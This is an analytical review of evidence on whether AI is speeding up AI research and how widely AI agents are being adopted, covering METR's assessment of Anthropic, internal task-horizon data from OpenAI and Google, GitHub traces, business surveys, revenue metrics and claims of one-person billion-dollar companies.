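A one-time jump can look like a faster pace. For example, a hypothetical index that used to rise by 10 points a year might gain 19 points in one year. If five of those points came from a single large training run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. In the next year, the index should rise by about 14 points if Ord is right and by about 19 if the whole speed-up lasts. After four months, the two predictions would differ by less than two points, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score on the public index.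 It could take a year or more of new models to tell them apart.

A fair comparison would also have to treat earlier jumps the same way. The public index jumped by 4.7 points when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, within METR's baseline period. If Anthropic's scores also jumped when it adopted reasoning, removing only the later jump would make the speed-up look too small. If a company does a larger training run every year, the resulting jumps are part of its normal pace.

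Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left in the public report, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the result more seriously. Outsiders can't judge how strong this reply is without seeing that evidence.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

The AECI scores show that Anthropic's models improved faster, but they don't show why. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

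The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the company would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would then be 40% of Anthropic's progress in October.

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic's use of compute kept growing, but that could explain a faster pace only if the growth had sped up, and METR found that it hadn't. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted.

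The positive evidence for AI as the cause is weaker, at least in the public version. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their areas, and one said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Some researchers also saw early signs of AI contributing autonomously to several parts of the training process. But the timing would have been the same at a company with growing experience whose better models came from human research.

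When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the largest single advance, it said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance." The company had interviewed the staff involved but couldn't publish details. METR likewise concludes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes the situation a year later, so multiplying them wouldn't give AI's contribution over the whole year.

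Naam cites another possible explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of the acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because inputs other than training compute, such as staff and experiments, could have grown faster. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. AI's contribution is hard to separate from the growth in inputs because spending on AI agents is itself an input.

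METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

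Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

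METR's access did reveal how Anthropic had worded its estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. The company has set a threshold at two years of progress in one, and reaching it is supposed to trigger stronger security and monitoring. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low but added that a factor above two was plausible.

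METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is technically below the threshold, but "about two" would have been more accurate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

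### Horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

METR's measurements at Anthropic mostly come from benchmarks whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI and Google have published records of real research tasks. Naam uses these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its agents succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. An update in November added later months and changed the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, but for only one period. Google's data can therefore show the length of the tasks that agents complete there, but not how fast that length is growing.

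Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For comparison, he converts scores on the capabilities index into time horizons at the same success rate, assuming that the time horizon doubles with every five points.

| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Ratio of benchmark estimate to internal horizon | Implied benchmark estimate |
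|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | 6.2 hours |

The benchmark estimates are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold gap depends on the assumption that the conversion still holds for stronger models.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is plausible given OpenAI's own *Research acceleration*, which reports a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October. On a curve through both points, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.45 each time task length doubles, which is within the usual range for METR's curves. The curve also implies a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. This is only a rough check, because Naam adjusted his figure and OpenAI's 46% is unadjusted.

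His claim about growth is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. He finds that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. But on two-to-four-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That gain of 0.15 log-odds a month is about the same as on METR's tasks.

Both results can be correct. Most of the gain may have come before June, or agents may have improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Uneven improvement of this kind would flatten the curve and slow the growth of the 80% horizon, and METR has warned that this can happen with its own data. Naam's evidence that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks agents can complete is therefore stronger than his evidence that real progress is much slower.

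### Reconciling short horizons with faster progress

Different success thresholds explain some of the difference between headline figures. OpenAI's 16 minutes is for 80% success and METR's "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is for 50%, so the gap of at least 60-fold between them is not a like-for-like comparison. Naam avoids this mistake by using 80% on both sides.

An 80% threshold is very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this shortens its 80% horizon by a factor of five and its 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. If more than 20% were impossible, the 80% horizon would not exist. Naam adjusts for impossible requests and says the uncertainty in the adjustment does not change any of his overall conclusions much.

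Much of the remaining gap could come from the figures for how long tasks take humans. METR's times come from people new to each project, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, METR's times have to be shortened to make the two comparable.

| How much faster insiders are | Benchmark estimate in insiders' time | Gap to OpenAI's 16 minutes |
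|---|---|---|
| No difference | 8.8 hours | 33× |
| 5 times | 106 minutes | 6.6× |
| 10 times | 53 minutes | 3.3× |
| 18 times | 29 minutes | 1.8× |

Naam points out that his gaps exceed the tenfold difference people had expected. But the remaining factor of 3.3 is only 1.7 doublings, or about seven months at METR's 131-day rate. Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters he criticises knew benchmark times and real times could differ considerably.

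The choice of tasks can also distort measured growth, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. In a made-up example, an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 70% on easy three-hour tasks and from 10% to 40% on hard ones. If the share of hard tasks grows from 20% to 80% over the same period, the overall success rate rises only from 34% to 46%. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed.

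Agents with short horizons can still speed up research when people help them. Suppose a researcher needs three hours for a task, spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and has to do the whole task herself when it fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating makes her 1.13 times as fast on average. At 46%, it makes her 1.54 times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than not. She gains more if she can use parts of a failed attempt. Anthropic's staff described this kind of assistance to METR, so a horizon of minutes at OpenAI doesn't rule out a doubled pace at Anthropic.

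A doubled pace on the AECI also doesn't mean that AI has become twice as useful in research. METR says its estimate could be too high because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index can also miss real advances. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI is now solving famous open problems.

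The two sets of evidence also come from different companies and models. Naam relies on agents working inside OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate includes Anthropic models that had finished training only weeks earlier. Anthropic hasn't published success rates by task length in as much detail as OpenAI has, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's real research tasks show the same acceleration as its benchmark scores. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

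## Counts and surveys of adoption

Usage logs and internal records each cover only one AI company's customers or staff. To measure how far agents have spread across an economy, researchers either count the traces agents leave in public or survey firms and workers. Both methods depend on a definition, and changing it can shift the result by more than a year of real growth would.

### What counts as one agent

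"One agent" can mean a product such as Claude Code, an account that uses it, a session, or a running process (one copy of the program at work). Suppose a company has 200 employees with accounts, who each open five sessions a day. Every session starts a main agent and two helpers, which all run for 20 minutes. If each session starts five helpers a year later and nothing else changes, the number of processes started each day doubles from 3,000 to 6,000, while the number of products, accounts and sessions stays the same.

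| Unit | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts | 200 | 200 |
| Sessions per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Processes started per day | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Processes running at an average moment | 42 | 83 |

Depending on how agents are counted, the company has between one and 6,000, and the number either doubled or didn't grow. Real data show similar differences. Anthropic's study of expertise covers about 1.7 sessions per person, and the heaviest users in OpenAI's logs run several agents at once.

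Registries and indexes of agents usually count products. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) maintain detection rules for 63 coding agents, up from just over 50 in their earlier list. The number of products is a poor guide to how much people use agents, because a few of these products account for most of the use and a longer list may only mean that somebody searched harder.

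### Traces on GitHub

Coding agents are the easiest kind to count, because many of them sign their work. Robbes and colleagues look for four kinds of trace in public GitHub projects:

- files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md
- commits that name an agent as author or co-author
- branches whose names follow an agent's convention, such as a "copilot/" prefix
- pull requests labelled with an agent's name

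In a manual check of about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests, only 0.5–1% were clearly false positives. Missed agents are a bigger problem, because users can switch off the line that credits the agent in commits or keep instruction files out of the project, and the search doesn't cover private projects.

Each estimate is a range because its upper end allows for some of this hidden use. In April 2026, only 65% of the established projects with agent files also had a commit that the rules could attribute to an agent. The search also found 15,015 projects with agent commits but no agent files. If the rules miss agent use equally often in projects without agent files, about 23,200 of those projects used agents. This raises the estimate from 26.5% to 32.9% of projects.

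| Date | Projects | Share with traces of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Established projects | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 established projects | 22.2–28.7% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 established projects | 26.5–32.9% |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 new projects | 71.8–76.2% |

The October estimate comes from the same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). If it used the same sample and rules, the share rose by about two percentage points (0.13 in log-odds) a month until April. But a project counts if it has had at least one agent commit since January 2025, even if it has since stopped using agents. The series therefore measures how many projects have ever used an agent, and it can hardly fall.

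The last row comes from a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers projects created after 29 August 2025. Adding them to the established projects would raise the lower estimate for the same day from 26.5% to 30.6%. However, the selection criteria favour projects that use agents. Each project needs at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a project only weeks old is much more likely to reach those thresholds if an agent writes the code. Many of the new projects are also tools for working with agents.

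*The Customer Is the Builder*, by Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), counts commits instead of projects. Their search found 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, which is a doubling time of 2.8 months. The count is a poor measure of the number of agents or users, since one group of projects, the Craft suite, produced about 7,200 such commits in 12 days. Copies of the same project can also inflate the count, and a change in a tool's default credit setting would change it even if nobody worked differently.

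The choice of trace even affects which agent seems most popular. Claude Code accounts for 87% of the commits that Malo and colleagues found. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead uses a data set of pull requests, identified mainly by branch names and bot accounts. Among 539 popular Python projects, it found 304 with work by OpenAI's Codex and only 58 with work by Claude Code. The two studies cover different projects and periods, but method also explains part of the difference. Codex typically leaves traces in pull requests rather than commits, so a search for commit credits misses much of its work.

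### Surveys of AI and surveys of agents

Surveys also reach firms that write no public code. Most surveys ask about AI in general, including chatbots and older forms of machine learning. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
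| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Allen attributes the differences mainly to sampling and the unit of analysis. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If the share of these large firms using AI rose by 20 percentage points, the share of all firms using it would rise by only 0.2 points, while the share of workers at firms using AI would rise by 11 points. A survey that counts every firm equally can therefore show little change even when many large firms adopt AI.

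Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that it raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, so the remaining 46 points must have other causes. Allen suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

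Surveys that separate agents from other AI find that far fewer people use agents. The investment bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme in August 2026, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% used agentic AI, apparently meaning 18% of the AI users. These graduates don't represent all small firms. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos in which half of small-business workers used AI. Of those users, 6% automated workflows with minimal human involvement, which is about 3% of all small-business workers.

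### McKinsey's question about agents

The consulting firm McKinsey asks directly about agents, which it defines as AI systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow." In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

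The two surveys were about ten months apart, so the share at large companies rose by 1.3 points a month, or nearly 0.06 in log-odds. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since the 40% would have a margin of error of about four points if the 595 respondents from large companies were a random sample. But the sample changed from 1,993 participants in 105 countries in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, to 1,719 in 97 countries in 2026. Of the 2026 participants, 552 had also answered the 2025 survey. McKinsey checked its findings about staff numbers against this group, and a separate result for their use of agents would show whether the rise holds among the same people.

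The 40% is also a poor measure of how many agents these companies run. A company counts if it is scaling agents in at least one business function, however many it runs. Among respondents from companies of all sizes, no more than 12% said their company was scaling agents in any given function, such as IT or marketing.

The wording of McKinsey's longer survey series on AI in general has changed several times. To count as an adopter in 2017, a company had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it needed at least one AI capability built into its processes or products. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one. The question therefore changed between the 2024 survey, which found 78% adoption, and the 2025 survey, which found 88%, a rise PPC Land describes as a significant jump. If the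 newer wording is stricter, as it seems to be, the real rise was larger. In 2026 the share was 89%, which leaves little room for further growth in the series.

### The Census question that changed

The Census Bureau's survey provides the most frequent series, with results published every two weeks. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and sends each panel the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. About 10% of the businesses responded during a recent three-month period, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who include Census Bureau economists.

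From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions." A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Neither version counts agents separately, although the old question listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI.

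The old wording made adoption look weak. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share using AI had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and described demand for AI as surprisingly flimsy. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* called the official rate implausibly low and used spending records to estimate that 46.6% of businesses used AI. Those records cover only customers of Ramp's corporate cards and expense software, and they miss firms that use only free tools.

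The pace of adoption under the two questions depends on the scale.

| | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 months from September 2023 | 8 months from December 2025 |
| Share of firms | 3.7% to about 10% | about 18% to 22% |
| Percentage points per month | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds per month | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Doubling time at that pace | 18 months | 28 months |

The pace doubled in percentage points but fell by about a quarter in log-odds, because a one-point gain is a smaller step in log-odds at 20% than at 5%. The increase in points is the firmer result. If rounding put the 18% and the 22% each off by up to half a point, the new pace is between 0.38 and 0.63 points a month, well above the old one. In log-odds it is between 0.024 and 0.039, and the upper end is almost the same as the old pace.

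The rise was also uneven over the eight months. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. Bonney and colleagues still put it at about 18% in April, when firms' stated plans implied 22% by the autumn. Most of the four-point rise therefore came after April, at about one point a month, so estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on which months are compared.

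#### Why the two series can't be joined

Treating the two questions as one series would produce a jump of eight points around November 2025, almost three years of growth at the old pace. The tracker on Poleg's website *Old/New* avoids this by showing the change as a break in the chart. To draw one continuous line, an analyst has to estimate how firms would have answered the old question in August 2026, and the estimate depends on what stays constant between the two questions.

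| Assumption | Estimated answer to the old question | Points per month since the change |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio stays at 10 to 18 | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| The gap in log-odds stays the same | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| The gap stays at 8 points | 14% | 0.50 |

Adoption barely sped up under the first assumption, but its pace doubled under the last. Allen's figures for single industries suggest that none of the three assumptions is reliable. In professional services, such as law and consulting, the new wording raised the share by 10.6 points, from about 23% to 33%, a ratio of 1.5. In manufacturing, it raised the share by 7.5 points, from about 5% to 12%, a ratio of 2.6. The gap in log-odds was about twice as large in manufacturing. As adoption spreads to different industries, the relation between the two questions for the whole economy will change.

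The Census Bureau could have measured how answers to the old and new questions relate by giving each question to a random half of the sample over the same period. About 10,000 firms would then have answered each one in a typical two-week round. If the responses behaved like a simple random sample, the measured gap would be within about one percentage point of its true value, or within about 0.4 points after a full cycle of six panels. A few months of overlap would link the two series at the time of the change, but it couldn't show how firms would have answered the new question in 2023, and the relation could drift again afterwards. Asking a small group of firms the old question every year would reveal such a drift.

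### Users, tokens and run rates

AI companies also report how many people use their products, how much text their models process and how much money they earn. These figures are more recent than most surveys, but each reflects other changes besides the spread of agents.

The number of users depends on how often someone has to use a product to be counted. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Over the year, these shares had grown by 31%, 34% and 32% respectively. The choice of threshold therefore changed the share of workers counted as users by a factor of more than three, but hardly affected the growth rate. Company figures can be used to measure growth only if the definition of a user stays the same. If a company switches from monthly to weekly users, or starts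 to count people who encounter its AI inside another product, its new figures can't be compared directly with its old ones.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. A model that reasons longer uses more of them for the same task. Agents also use many tokens because they usually send the history of the task back to the model at every step. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and adds 2,000 at each step, the model reads 140,000 tokens over 10 steps and 480,000 over 20, so doubling the steps multiplies the tokens by about 3.4. The total also depends on whether the company counts text that the model has already processed and stored.

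Revenue equals the amount of use multiplied by its price, so when prices fall, revenue understates growth in use. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later, a 39-fold fall, though on only one benchmark. In McKinsey's report, senior fellow Michael Chui says that token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen, so total spending is rising. About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, so a price cut could raise their use even if the agents stayed the same.

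In the invented example below, the number of users grows by half in a year and each user gives agents twice as many tasks. Each task takes four times as many tokens, and the price per token falls by 80%.

| Indicator | Growth in the year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Tasks | 3× | 8 months |
| Tokens | 12× | 3.3 months |
| Revenue | 2.4× | 9.5 months |

All four figures are correct, but use would appear to be growing far faster on a chart of tokens than on a chart of users. The number of tasks comes closest to measuring how much work people hand over. However, counting tasks requires a fixed definition of a task, and even then a one-minute request counts the same as a day-long one.

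Companies often report revenue as a run rate, which scales up a recent period to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate depends on the length of that period. If monthly revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion and then to $1.44 billion, the last month times 12 gives $17.3 billion, while the quarter times four gives $14.6 billion. An analyst who mistook the monthly run rate for a later update of the quarterly one would see growth of almost 19%, although both describe the same quarter. A large one-off payment in the last month would raise the monthly run rate further.

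Run rates are usually unaudited, and companies choose when to announce them. Some companies may count the full price customers pay, while others count only what is left after a cloud provider takes its share. If the provider keeps 20%, a company that switched from counting its remaining share to counting the full price would report 25% more revenue from the same sales. Audited accounts that state which method they use would make the figures comparable over time. To measure agent adoption, the accounts would also have to separate agent products from chatbot subscriptions, which is difficult when one monthly fee covers both.

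## Business results of very small teams

The sales of firms that use AI agents are a closer measure of what those firms achieve with them than AI companies' revenue, which only measures what customers pay for agents. To sell a product, a firm has to find buyers, collect payment, handle complaints and obey the law, and timed task tests leave out most of this work. Sales also show that buyers thought the product was worth paying for. If one person with agents can run a business that used to need a large staff, the agents are probably doing whole jobs.

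Hindustan Times' *The Rise of Million-Dollar Companies With Just One Employee*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes Ben Broca, who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months of starting his company, he had 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year, with no employees. AI tools answer his email, write and debug code, sign up subscribers and grant refunds. But he had also raised $30 million from investors, and he was losing money on many accounts because of what he paid to use Anthropic's Claude. He has since switched to free Chinese models.

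### From a betting pool to a forecast

The extreme case is the one-person unicorn, a start-up run by one person and valued at $1 billion or more. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) made the idea widely known in February 2024. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian in an interview that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year such a company would exist. Confino places the interview at a September conference, while Mint's *What one needs to build a tech unicorn* dates the remark to a finance conference in October 2023.

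Altman seems to have meant a company's valuation, the price investors put on it. Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024) calls that too loose a test, because a famous founder could raise money at a billion-dollar valuation with only an idea. It instead proposes a test of at least $100 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income scaled up to a year). Investors might value a company with that revenue at ten times as much. No one-person company was close to meeting this test at the time.

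Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked at a company conference in May 2025 when a one-person billion-dollar company would appear. He answered "2026" with 70 to 80% confidence, according to SUCCESS's *The Neurological Edge* (2026). Secondhand accounts agree on the year but not on the details. SUCCESS attributes the question to a reporter, while the video-summary site daax-dev attributes it to Mike Krieger, an Instagram co-founder who was then Anthropic's product chief. SUCCESS describes a company run by a single person, while Inshorts' *Billion-dollar company with just 1 human employee coming in 2026* describes one with a single human employee. Neither description specifies whether the billion refers to sales or valuation, or whether contractors count.

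### Medvi, the first claimed case

In April 2026, newspapers put forward a candidate for the one-person billion-dollar company, though it had two people. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026) profiles Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. He used AI to write the software and the website, make advertisements, handle customer service and analyse the company's performance, and he outsourced what he couldn't do himself.

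Medvi outsources much of its work. Futurism's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* describes it as, in effect, a marketing wrapper for telehealth companies that prescribe the drugs and fulfil the orders. Pharmacies prepare the drugs, and some customers come through affiliates, marketers who earn money for each patient they send. Medvi therefore shows that two people with AI can handle the software and marketing for a very large volume of sales, but not that agents can do whole jobs, because other companies did the medical work.

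The $1 billion figure was also a revenue projection, not a completed year's sales or a valuation set by investors. According to Futurism, the original New York Times profile presented Medvi as on track to pass that amount.

Within days, doubts emerged about how Medvi had won its customers. Futurism reported that the company had shown AI-generated images of patients who didn't exist, and that social media accounts with fake doctors were advertising it. In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading claims on a Medvi-branded site. Gallagher replied that an affiliate ran that site and that his company had never received such a letter. The research firm Forrester advised scepticism in *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*. Any sales that came from misleading advertising are poor evidence of what agents can do.

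No later claimant seems to have drawn similar attention. In November, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) discussed a million-dollar target instead of a billion-dollar one.

### Tiny companies before AI agents

Small teams built very valuable companies long before AI agents existed. Krieger replied to Amodei's prediction that it wasn't that crazy, since he had built Instagram, a billion-dollar company, with 13 people. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and two years later it agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had 55 employees. The table compares Instagram and WhatsApp with the dating site Plenty of Fish and with Base44, an AI-powered app builder.

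| Company | Year of sale | Staff | Price | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2012 | 13 | $1 billion | $77 million |
| WhatsApp | 2014 | 55 | $19 billion | $345 million |
| Plenty of Fish | 2015 | about 75 | $575 million | $8 million |
| Base44 | 2025 | 8 | $80 million | $10 million |

Base44 is the only one of the four from the period of AI agents, and it sold for about an eighth as much per employee as Instagram. Confino reports that in 2008 the founder of Plenty of Fish was its only employee and the site made $10 million in profit.

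The highest price per employee rose 4.5-fold in the 22 months between the Instagram deal and the WhatsApp deal in 2014, doubling about every ten months. At that rate, it would have reached $1 billion by the middle of 2015. The two prices reflected how much Facebook wanted each company's users and did not measure how fast people's tools were improving.

### Why a record can't measure pace

A record can only rise, and luck alone can raise it. If each year's best company differed from the last only by luck, ten years would still produce about three records on average, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10). The first one-person billion-dollar company would also give only one date, which isn't enough to calculate a pace.

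Records also become more likely as more people try. If each new firm has the same small chance p of success and n firms try,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table assumes a chance of one in 10 million per firm, which never changes.

| New solo firms a year | Chance of a success within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 39% |
| 2 million | 18% | 63% |
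| 5 million | 39% | 92% |

More people are trying to start businesses alone. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that solo business filings in the United States have doubled since 2019. A San Francisco programme for solo founders received 4,500 applications for 10 places, nearly five times as many as in its first round about a year earlier. Agents may be one reason more people try, but a record result alone can't show whether it came from more attempts or better tools.

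Valuations add a further source of movement:

valuation = yearly revenue × multiple

The multiple is what investors will pay per dollar of revenue. At Every's multiple of 10, Broca's expected $10 million in revenue would make his company worth $100 million. At a multiple of 100, the same revenue would make it a one-person billion-dollar company. Mint suggests that the sharp fall in unicorns' staff numbers may be due as much to hype among venture capitalists as to real productivity gains. A record based on sales avoids this problem but still has the other two.

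### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee uses every company's result, and it can fall as well as rise. In *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*, an article from MIT's business school, Vereckey describes it as the new standard for start-ups. Founders and investors calculate it by dividing annual recurring revenue by the number of full-time equivalent employees, which counts two half-time workers as one.

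Paul Cheek, the lecturer whose views the article presents, compares revenue per employee at two companies. Bench, a bookkeeping service, earned as little as $23,000 per employee before it filed for bankruptcy. Bolt.new, which sells an AI tool for building apps, reached $1.3 million per employee within five months of its founding. The ratio is 57 to 1, but Cheek chose a failing company and a successful one from different industries. Bookkeeping takes many hours of staff time per customer, while a software company can add customers with little extra labour. Bolt.new's figure is also a run rate, which assumes that its March 2025 subscribers would stay for a year.

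Epoch AI compares OpenAI and Anthropic with large public technology companies and finds that both have remarkably high revenue per employee, though it cautions that the measure depends heavily on the sector. The two companies report revenue more often than staff numbers, so Epoch AI assumes that their staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. If a company reported 4,000 employees four months ago and had been growing by 5% a month, this method would put its staff at about 4,860 today. If hiring had since sped up to 10% a month, the company would actually have about 5,860 employees, and the estimate of revenue per employee would be 20% too high. Figures vary by source even for companies with audited accounts. Nvidia's annual report implies $5.1 million per employee, compared with $4.4 million in a list by Forbes.

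Taken at face value, Medvi's projected revenue of $1.8 billion would be $900 million per employee, about 180 times Nvidia's figure. Outsourcing explains much of that. The invented example below shows three ways for a firm to raise its revenue per employee from $250,000 to $1 million. Value added is revenue minus purchases from other firms. These purchases include AI services but not contractors' fees. The last column divides value added by the total number of employees and full-time contractors.

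| | Revenue | Purchases | Employees | Contractors | Revenue per employee | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | $2 million | 40 | 0 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Replaces 30 employees with contractors | $10 million | $2 million | 10 | 30 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Resells another firm's products | $40 million | $32 million | 40 | 0 | $1 million | $200,000 |
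| Replaces 30 employees with agents | $10 million | $2.5 million | 10 | 0 | $1 million | $750,000 |

Value added per worker can rise because a company uses AI agents, but also because it sells AI. When demand for AI models surges, the companies that sell them earn more per employee even if their staff work as before. SUCCESS puts Midjourney, which sells AI-generated images, at roughly $500 million in revenue with around 100 employees. That revenue of about $5 million per employee reflects demand for its product as well as the way its staff work.

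Comparisons across many firms suggest a much smaller difference than Cheek's pair does. Rembrand Koning, who studies entrepreneurship at Harvard Business School, examined 50,000 start-ups with colleagues and found that those focused on AI tended to have 25% fewer employees. At equal revenue, that would make revenue per employee 1.33 times as high. This result doesn't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of firms' choice of product. A cleaner study would follow companies that sell no AI, such as travel agencies or accounting firms, and compare those that adopt agents with similar ones that don't.

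Competition makes revenue per employee a limited measure of how much agents have improved. Troy Johnston, who runs an AI-assisted app business alone, worries that others can copy it as easily as he built it. If every accountant gets equally good agents, they may all cut their prices, which would pass the gain to their customers. Revenue per employee could then stay flat even if the agents improve a great deal.

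### A share of new firms instead of a record

A sturdier indicator would follow all the new firms of each year and report how many become large in sales while staying small in staff:

share = small new firms that pass the revenue threshold / all new firms of that year

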